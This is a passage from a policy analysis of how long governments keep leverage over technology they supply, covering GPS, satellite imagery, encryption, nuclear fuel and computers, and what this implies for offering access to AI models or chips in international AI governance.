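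A believable promise not to interfere would weaken that case. The United States made something like one in September 2007, when it decided to buy its next satellites, GPS III, without the equipment for selective availability. The government's page *Selective Availability* explains that this would make the 2000 decision permanent and remove an uncertainty that had worried civilian users. But the promise came five years after Europe had committed its money, and the United States could still jam the signal. An earlier promise might have persuaded some European governments, but it would hardly have persuaded China, whose armed forces would need satellite navigation most in a war with the United States. China also tried sharing a system with Europe, and agreed in 2003 to put €200 million into Galileo. Europe kept China out of the encrypted government service, and China went on to expand BeiDou.

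The backups to GPS took a long time to build. Almost 18 years passed between the European Commission's proposal for Galileo and the system's first services, and 26 between China's approval of BeiDou and its worldwide coverage. Ordinary phones now combine GPS signals with those of Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS, so most people would barely notice if the United States turned off the civilian GPS signal, and threatening to do so would achieve little.

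### Ukraine's images in March 2025

In early March 2025, Ukrainian users of a satellite image service run by the American company Maxar received notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request". Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025) reports that the order came from the US government, which had paused its support for Ukraine. The service, which Maxar ran for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave more than 55 partner countries access to unclassified images that the US government had ordered from commercial satellites.

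Ukraine lost these images but could still buy others. Industry sources told Breaking Defense (*NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery*, 2025) that the US government had not stopped companies from photographing Ukraine or selling to it directly. Ukraine could also use a radar satellite that a Ukrainian charity had paid Iceye for in 2022, and France said it was still sharing intelligence. None of these sources fully replaced the American service, because buying images costs money and a single satellite passes over a given place only occasionally.

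Ukraine regained access to Maxar satellite imagery on March 12, after about a week without it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The day before, in talks with American officials, Ukraine had accepted a proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire, and the United States had agreed to resume military aid.

The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but the images were only a small part of it. Washington was also withholding weapons and its own intelligence, which Ukraine could not replace so easily. Clayton and colleagues describe this kind of bundle, in which a customer who resists stands to lose several things at once. A threat to withdraw only the images would have been much weaker, because other companies were ready to sell them.

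### Images withheld in 2026

Satellite image companies had restricted pictures of wars before the war with Iran. Starting in October 2023, Planet Labs and Maxar limited or delayed images of Gaza. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to restrict images of its territory because it feared Russia would use them. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) calls the restrictions during the war with Iran unprecedented in scope and duration.

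On March 6, 2026, the satellite imaging company Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the hold to fourteen days and added all of Iran. On April 4, at the US government's request, it made the hold indefinite and backdated it to early March. Planet restored its supply in July but later imposed new restrictions. By November 30 these also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use satellite images to assess damage to civilian areas, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

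Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using the images to aim at American forces, and that he was not sure what an indefinite hold added. He suspected the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. His argument is strong for ships and aircraft, which will have moved after two weeks, but weaker for buildings, because an attacker could use an old image to see which ones its missiles had missed.

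Iran, the country Washington most wanted to deny images, could still get some from Chinese suppliers. In 2024 it had acquired a satellite that a Chinese company built and launched, and several news organisations reported that it was also getting images from China during the war. On May 8 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images. One of them, MizarVision, had publicly posted pictures of American military activity.

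Journalists bought images from Airbus, the European aerospace company, for a few hundred dollars each, or went to resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. These sources worked well for checking a place a reporter already knew about, but they could not replace Planet's fleet of more than 200 satellites, which can photograph most of the world's land every day. Logan Williams of Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public information, told CJR that this coverage had helped his team find new stories and follow ships hiding their positions.

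Many people also turned to Copernicus, the European programme that gives away images from its Sentinel satellites, but the owner of a free service can still delay it. On May 26 the United States asked the EU to hold back new Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. The Council of the EU agreed on July 13 in *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), on the grounds that other states or armed groups might use the images against the EU or its allies. Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it void without explaining why.

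The delays went beyond that decision. In late October Bellingcat reported that since March the EU had been publishing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours late, instead of within a few hours. It found delays in four regions, from the eastern Mediterranean to the Gulf of Oman. On November 5 the European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not name the places, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A day's delay makes little difference to someone studying crops or mapping a destroyed town, but it matters much more to a reporter checking a government's account of last night's air strike. Anyone who had already downloaded older Sentinel images could keep using them.

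### What a cut-off costs the supplier

If a supplier has never cut anyone off, its customers can't be sure that it would. Once it does, its next threat is more believable, but every customer also has a reason to prepare for it. How much the supplier loses depends on how quickly customers can replace the service. Suppose its leverage over a customer would otherwise last indefinitely and be worth the same amount each year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, if the customer needs T years to replace the service, the supplier loses 1/1.05ᵀ of the leverage's total value. That is 42 per cent if the replacement takes 18 years, as Galileo did, and 95 per cent if it takes one.

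Customers can now replace a supplier's radar images relatively quickly. Poland ordered three satellites from Iceye in May 2025, two months after Ukraine's access to satellite images was suspended, and the first reached orbit in November. In December Germany's armed forces ordered radar images worth about €1.7 billion from a joint venture between Iceye and the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Customers could move this quickly because Iceye was already producing satellites in series, whereas nobody was selling ready-made navigation systems in 1999.

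These orders do not prove that the suspension drove customers away. Russia's invasion had already convinced European governments that they needed more reconnaissance, and governments rarely plan a satellite purchase in two months. The United Arab Emirates launched the first of its radar satellites in August 2024 and Pakistan launched the first of five new satellites in January 2025, both before the suspension. CJR reports that after the suspension more governments asked companies about "sovereign" systems, which they would control themselves. These enquiries are more direct evidence, but they may not lead to purchases. One of the companies approached was Vantor, the new name for Maxar's imagery business, so some of the money spent on independence may go to American suppliers.

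Some customers came to rely more on an American company. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026) announced that Germany's interior ministry had bought dedicated satellite capacity from Planet, with the data stored in Europe. European storage protects images that Planet has already delivered, but Planet still needs American licences for its satellites, so Washington could interrupt the supply of new images. Planet's defence and intelligence business also grew by more than half in 2025, the year Ukraine's access was suspended. It might have grown faster without the suspension, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

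The 2026 restrictions may do more damage because they affected many customers who had no part in the war, such as the insurers, commodity traders and researchers who buy from Planet. Washington wanted nothing from these customers, so they could not get their images back by making a concession. Their only protection is a second supplier, and a company that buys a few images can find one much faster than a government can build a satellite. Some experts told CJR that such customers might move to foreign companies, but in May, two months into the restrictions, this was still a prediction. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers from a country outside American control, but it still has to find the country and raise the money.

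NEWSru.co.il reported on December 2, 2026 that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry. Supporters expect this to give the government tighter control over what companies sell abroad. Kevin O'Connell, the head of the government's Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same areas. Tighter rules would make the next American cut-off more complete, and would give foreign customers who expect a cut-off more reason to sign with another supplier beforehand.

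## How long leverage lasted and what determined it

A supplier's leverage outlasts the publication of its technology. Somebody first has to turn the know-how into something customers can use, and the supplier has to accept that its conditions no longer work. The table gives three dates for each case: when enough know-how was public for a capable outsider to start work, when a customer could get a usable substitute without the supplier's permission, and when the US government dropped or rewrote its condition. Dates marked with an asterisk are judgements.

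| Case | Know-how public | Usable substitute | Condition dropped or rewritten | Years from know-how to substitute | Years from substitute to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1977 | 1991, PGP* | January 2000 | 14 | 9 |
| Satellite imagery | 1972, Landsat* | 1986, SPOT* | 1994 | 14 | 8 |
| Reactor fuel | 1960, centrifuge reports* | Early 1970s, Soviet sales | 1982, Tarapur only* | About 12 | About 10 |
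| Gas centrifuges | 1960 | Early 1980s, Pakistan* | Controls still in force | About 20 | Over 40 so far |
| Fast computers | 1994, Beowulf* | 2000, clusters above the limit* | January 2001* | 6 | About 1 |
| Airliner engines (China) | By the 1980s* | 2028–2030, expected | Controls still in force | About 40 or more | – |
| Satellite navigation | 1990* | Mid-1990s, radio corrections* | May 2000 | About 5 | About 5 |

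In the five cases where Washington changed its condition, it did so between one and ten years after a substitute appeared, with a median of eight. But several of these intervals depend on the customer. PGP was a usable substitute in 1991 for someone willing to install it and learn it. For someone who wanted strong encryption in an ordinary browser, it is better to count from SafePassage, which existed by 1997, and this shortens the interval from nine years to three. SPOT's 10-metre images were good enough for finding airfields, but a customer who needed one-metre images had no foreign source in 1994, so for that customer Washington loosened its rules before a substitute existed.

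How soon policy changes after a substitute appears also depends on whether officials have to look for substitutes. They revised the computer limits often. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) describes that month's increase as the president's sixth revision. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, one earlier review found that widely available machines had "more than exceeded our 1995 control levels". By contrast, nobody formally reviewed the limit on images of Israel until 2017, and it lasted 14 years after foreign satellites had clearly surpassed it.

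### Fixed needs and moving frontiers

A substitute that is worse than the supplier's product ends the supplier's leverage if buyers would gain nothing from the better product. For example, a user whose cipher nobody can break gains nothing from a stronger one. But an airline gains from every further cut in fuel use, so a worse substitute only reduces the supplier's leverage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier's product starts with a performance of 1 and doubles every two years, while a substitute follows exactly six years behind at the same price. One customer needs a performance of 8, which is worth 100 a year to it, and has no use for more. The supplier reaches that level in year 6 and the substitute in year 12. For those six years, the supplier's product is worth 100 a year more to the customer than the substitute, and after that the two are worth the same.

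Another customer gains 10 a year from every doubling. The supplier is always three doublings ahead, so its product is worth 30 a year more than the substitute for as long as the lag lasts. In general, the yearly value of the gap is

worth of one doubling × lag ÷ time per doubling.

| Years per doubling | Lag in years | Worth of one doubling | Yearly value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
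| 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

If keeping a promise to the supplier cost the customer 25 a year, the customer would have reason to keep it only in the top row. Slower progress, a shorter lag or less use for extra performance would each end the bargain. The supplier can ask more of the customer with a fixed need while no one else can meet that need, but only the customer who always wants more performance has reason to keep a promise for thirty years.

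The same product can serve customers who need a fixed level of performance and customers who need the best available. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which is 30 to 60 times the speed that officially defined a supercomputer in 1991. If rated speed was all that mattered, a laboratory could have used one of these desktops for a calculation that needed a supercomputer in 1991. A weather bureau would still have wanted the fastest computer it could get. Similarly, a basic centrifuge from the 1960s is good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb, but a company selling reactor fuel has to compete with companies that use much better machines.

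A fixed need can still change slowly. A 56-bit key was hard to break in 1977, but by 1998 a small nonprofit could break one easily. Encryption still counts as a fixed need because programmers could lengthen the keys in free software at almost no cost.

### What studies of diffusion measure

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. Records often do not show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. Growth is fast at first and then slows, so a country where it is slowing more sharply than in another probably started later. They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs and got plausible and precise estimates for 836 of them.

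On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, and the median was 35 years. In the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the 2008 estimates, and differences between countries for 18 per cent. Countries also adopted newer technologies faster. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later.

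In their model, if productivity grows by 1.4 per cent a year, as it did in the postwar United States, each extra year a country lags behind the frontier lowers its income by about 2 per cent. A country that stayed ten years behind would remain about 18 per cent poorer, even though it grew just as fast.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this research to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 119 for steam and motor ships to 2 for 4G mobile networks. The lag shrank much faster for technologies invented after 1990, but the data include only three of these, all generations of mobile network. A recent invention does not always spread quickly. Fink and colleagues date personal computers, mobile phones and electric cars all to 1973, yet the average lag was 14 years for computers and phones and 37 for electric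 cars.

These lags cannot simply fill the gaps in the table, because a country can adopt a technology and still depend on its supplier. A country that imports its first computers, for example, adopts them by becoming a customer, so faster adoption can give a supplier more leverage.

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, came closer to measuring when substitutes appear. They measured the time between the first commercial sale and the entry of competitors for 46 major new products in the United States. This interval fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. This suggests that a company selling a new product should expect rivals soon. A government can expect to keep its leverage longer, because it can control all the companies under its jurisdiction and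 a new competitor may take years to match the original product.

Customers may also need more of a substitute than they can get. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling behind in how widely they used them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a gap takes about 17 years to halve.

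### Testing the explanations

Ease of copying does not predict the intervals in the table. Encryption software is the easiest of the seven technologies to copy, yet 14 years passed before PGP appeared and another nine before Washington gave way. For fast computers, which nobody can copy for free, the whole interval was about seven years. Ease of copying had more effect on how much control the supplier kept afterward. Nobody could attach conditions to a copy of PGP. But in 2026, 32 years after Washington began letting American companies sell detailed satellite images, it could still get them to withhold some.

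The number of suppliers mattered in several cases. India could turn to France for nuclear fuel in 1982, but had trouble finding any in the 2000s, when the main suppliers followed common rules. To test this more widely, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to restrict sales. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, and one after 1990.

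This is weaker support for her theory than it appears, because the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, the two powers that would have had to do the restricting. Without them, one new nuclear state emerged every six years before the group existed and one every eight years between 1975 and 1990. The rate fell more after the Cold War. Gheorghe attributes that larger fall to American dominance, which made the group stronger, but the end of the Cold War may also have changed how much countries wanted the bomb.

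Centrifuges and engines are hard to make, which helps explain why the controls on them have lasted longest. Satellites are hard to build too, but a single foreign operator can sell images to customers everywhere. Each government that wanted its own centrifuges had to learn to make them itself or find help. A single rival engine maker could serve many airlines, but only if its engine was nearly as good as the existing ones.

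The table understates how long suppliers of continuing services kept their power, because a government can drop one condition and still be able to impose another. Washington stopped degrading the GPS signal in 2000, but it could still have cut most users off during the more than 16 years before Galileo offered its first services.

Customers' motives and abilities explain much of the variation within a single case. Brazil's navy took about eight years to enrich uranium and Iran took 21, while Libya never managed it. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: a country gains access to it, puts it to use, fits it into its organisations and then faces other governments' attempts to stop it. A country that lacks sufficient motivation can stall at any of the first three.

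Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted its programme partly as something to bargain away. It is easier to strike a deal with a government like that, however much it knows about centrifuges. Motive is difficult to test, though, because analysts can easily infer from a government's success that it badly wanted the bomb.

Suppliers can also lose leverage by breaking their own promises. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) argues that countries have less reason to give up nuclear programmes because Washington has repeatedly punished governments that did so. The Agreed Framework, for example, froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, but the United States kept delaying the benefits it had promised. North Korea meanwhile started a secret enrichment programme, using centrifuge designs from Khan. Because North Korea had both a substitute for plutonium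 and a reason to doubt the American offer, the case cannot show which mattered more.

### The cases that left no record

Famous failures of supplier leverage are easy to find because they produced lawsuits, hearings and complaints from exporters. When a customer keeps a promise because it fears losing its supplier, there may be nothing to record. Bell (2023) counts leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes among the successes of American nonproliferation policy, but a list of successes is biased towards cases where leverage worked.

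Research on sanctions has the same problem. In *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, Nooruddin (2002) objected that earlier studies looked only at sanctions that governments had imposed. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and the fear of sanctions stops 16 of them. The other four go ahead, and sanctions make one of them give up. A study of imposed sanctions would find one success in four, although the policy stopped 17 of the 20 governments. Nooruddin therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimates when governments impose sanctions and whether the sanctions work.

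Reviewers of a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller made a similar point in ISSF, an online forum on international security. Leaders consider sanctions before deciding whether to pursue a bomb, so the main effect of sanctions may be to keep programmes from starting. For the same reason, the seven cases in the table probably make leverage look shorter-lived than it usually is. Leaving out the two controls still in force would add to this bias. But some failures are also invisible, because a customer that buys elsewhere may leave as little record as one that complies.

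The cases are also not independent. The Clinton administration made four of the five changes, in 1994, 2000 and January 2001. It took office just after the Cold War and wanted to help American exporters, so it might have loosened some of these controls even without substitutes. The best evidence that the end of the Cold War was not the whole explanation comes from satellites. The same administration allowed detailed optical images from 1994 but kept much stricter limits on radar images, which faced less foreign competition.

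### Failed controls and useful delay

A control that a government eventually abandons may still have been worthwhile. Judging whether it was means estimating when the buyer would have got the technology without it, and looking at what the government did with the extra time.

By this test, the limits on encryption exports did well for about twenty years after the know-how became public. The offer of export licences in return for key recovery failed, since it was meant to produce a lasting change in companies' products and did not. The later limits on computer exports delayed buyers little once they could link ordinary machines.

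The effect of secrecy and export controls on centrifuge programmes is harder to judge, because bad management also slowed some of them. The value of a delay also depends on what might happen before it ends. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government will lose interest in a bomb or lose power, the chance of such a change is 10 per cent over a two-year delay and 34 per cent over an eight-year delay. Events ended the programmes in Iraq and Libya before they succeeded, but not the one in Iran.

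## What the cases imply for offers of access to AI models

Some writers on AI policy want a new version of the nuclear bargain. A state would accept limits on its AI work, or inspections of it, in exchange for AI technology it could not easily make itself, much as Article IV of the NPT promised members help with nuclear power. How much a state would concede depends on what it can get without a bargain. In early December 2026, anyone could download a model about as good as the best one on sale three months earlier.

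### What the proposals give and require

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that would support each other. An international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that each member regulated its AI companies to a common standard. Companies would have to tell their government before training a very large model, protect the model's weights from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries with certified rules to import the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks.

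O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace as its model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the proposal's three commitments: member states would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict essential inputs to non-members.

In both plans, a state that refused would mainly lose hardware, and access to finished models is a secondary benefit. The US government has since begun to organise early access to models, though for a different purpose. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that on June 3, 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release, and that officials previewed it to AI companies in August. Developers submit their models voluntarily. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.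 Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that "trusted partners", whom the government has not named, get early access to the most powerful models. A foreign government might promise something in return for a place among these partners.

### How far behind the free models are

The usual measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is the time since a closed model first matched the current performance of the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag from an index that puts models of different dates on a common scale. On December 3 the best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight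 model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a more lenient test. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. By this test, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the 2026 figure would be six months. The average gap in ability was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

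Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models. The table includes their results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, and later figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

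| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Finding and exploiting security flaws | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading open-weight models | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
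| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Finding and exploiting security flaws | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at each date | General | 4 months |

A model can be close to the frontier overall but further behind at a particular task. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

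The shortest estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. But even ten months is very short compared with the earlier cases. Encryption users waited 14 years for PGP after the essential research became public.

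### The AI Diffusion rule

The US government faced the problem of free substitutes in January 2025, when it wrote its first export controls on model weights. The AI Diffusion rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, officials would refuse licences by default unless the weights were going to one of a short list of mostly allied destinations. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could export such weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

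The rule did not cover weights that anyone could already download. Its official summary in the Federal Register limits the new control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the most powerful published one, even if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Power was measured by the number of operations needed for training. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, another company's closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the threshold as rising as more powerful models are published.

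In effect, BIS had written a foreign availability test into the definition of what it controlled. Companies could classify their own models, with guidance from BIS or technical opinions from government experts, and would not have to file a claim and wait for officials to assess it. Weights published by an American company also counted as a substitute. The limit on satellite images of Israel had also depended on what others were selling, but it did not change for years because nobody properly checked what was on sale.

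The rule's weakness, like that of the MTOPS limit on computers, was its measure. A count of training operations describes the resources used to train a model better than it describes what the model can do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a closed model released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. The two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, 147 and 148. Had the rule still been in force, Kimi K2.5 would not have raised the threshold, because its training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4's weights would have remained under control even though anyone could download a model about as good. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but the model would have been controlled unless the true figure was less than a fifth of the estimate.

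When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The rule's immediate effect would have been on chips. It sorted countries into tiers, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes programmes through which approved users in most countries could get AI chips under security and reporting conditions. This access-based inducement was much like Belfield's, but it was offered to companies as well as governments.

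In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, and BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on May 15. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS promised a replacement. The administration's later policies put more emphasis on winning users. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* said that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards, and it left developers free to publish their weights. In October 2025 the government asked for comments on a programme to promote American AI exports. The 2026 testing framework also exempted open-weight models, though Mitchell reports that officials were considering whether to include them.

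Washington was thus encouraging American companies to publish substitutes for the closed models it might have bargained with. In the 1990s, the Coast Guard similarly broadcast corrections for the errors that the military was adding to GPS. The policy makes sense if the aim is to keep foreign users away from Chinese models, but users who can get an American model for free have no reason to promise anything in return for access.

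### Why American companies use Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), used the word "addicted", as Howard Lutnick had when he talked about selling American chips to China. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

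Airbnb, for example, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing.

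These companies could buy the best American models without promising anything to any government, yet they still preferred free ones for some jobs. A foreign government that had to accept inspections to get the best models would have even less reason to want them for such jobs. But customer service is a fairly undemanding use, so the report is little evidence of what a laboratory or an intelligence agency would concede for the best model.

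The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is stronger on security than on leverage. An altered model may be hard to trace inside other products, and it may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. But China cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb runs on its own servers. It can only withhold later versions, and according to the report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which is substantial but far less work than replacing a country's telephone equipment.

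The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is GLM-5.3, which an American developer judged comparable to a model only five months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model slightly further back. Six months therefore remains a fair estimate of the lag, but a lag of that length is no longer safe, because models six months old can now do much more damage.

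### Which precedents fit

Encryption is the closest precedent for model weights themselves, which anyone can copy as easily as PGP. Conditions attached to a published model are hard to enforce. The House report says users can strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

But the largest AI models, unlike PGP, cannot run on an ordinary personal computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models usually run on. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of these chips, and China has about 15 per cent. A country without chips can download Kimi K3.1 Pro but may have to rent foreign computers to serve it to millions of people, and their owners can set conditions. Hardware matters less for smaller jobs.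 Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

The computer export limits are a better guide to how an offer loses value over time. In AI, as in computing, the frontier keeps moving, and only customers who always want the best keep benefiting from access. With a lead of three to ten months, a twenty-year promise would have to be easy for the supplier to keep, or the supplier would have to offer something besides the lead.

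The supplier of a closed model accessed over the internet can immediately suspend a single customer, as happened when Ukraine lost access to satellite images in March 2025. Rival suppliers and free models limit how long that power lasts.

Reactors are a weaker comparison because they need fuel for decades, while a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Closed models differ from reactors too. A company can use a closed model's answers to train its own model, whereas India couldn't learn to enrich uranium by buying electricity from Tarapur. According to the House report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect such answers in bulk. An offer of access may therefore help the recipient build a substitute, unless the supplier can detect and stop this kind of copying.

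### What access can still buy

Gomes thinks restricting access mostly moves users elsewhere. If Western governments and companies withheld models without offering a supervised alternative, people would turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and regulators could see less of what they did. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of betting on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open models. If so, access to the best model is a weaker inducement, even when nobody else can match that model.

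The strongest evidence on the other side is a case where a few months mattered. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. A government whose banks and power stations ran on vulnerable software would have had good reason to promise something in return for access during those five months. It would have had much less reason to keep the promise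 afterward, unless it expected another such model and wanted early access to that one too.

Belfield's plan avoids the problem of freely available model weights by offering chips instead. He notes that each of the dual-use items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Gomes agrees that computing power is concentrated and also wants governments to supervise hardware, through an institution with some of the IAEA's functions. They differ mainly over whether to restrict access. Belfield would deny advanced chips to countries that refuse the rules, while Gomes would let models circulate and build the checks into the chips that run them.

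Chips are a stronger inducement than models, but Belfield's argument depends on dangerous AI needing a great many chips. He wrote in 2024 that no start-up or open-source group could afford to train a frontier model, and he accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Training Kimi K2.5, made by the start-up Moonshot, took about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations that he describes as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Belfield could fairly answer that Kimi K2.5 came after the frontier models and did not surpass them. If developers like Moonshot can only follow, control over chips still determines who leads, but not who has a capable model half a year later.

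Other critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it, lists their objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Experts disagree about the dangers, and nobody can predict well how AI will develop.

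The wide usefulness of AI does not by itself weaken an offer of access, because it gives more people in the recipient country something to gain, although more people would also lose something under limits on AI. The more serious objection is that violations are hard to detect, so a state could take the benefits and train a forbidden model in secret. Belfield replies that the largest training runs need huge, visible data centres. This is true of frontier models, but not of models trained with a small fraction of the computing power.

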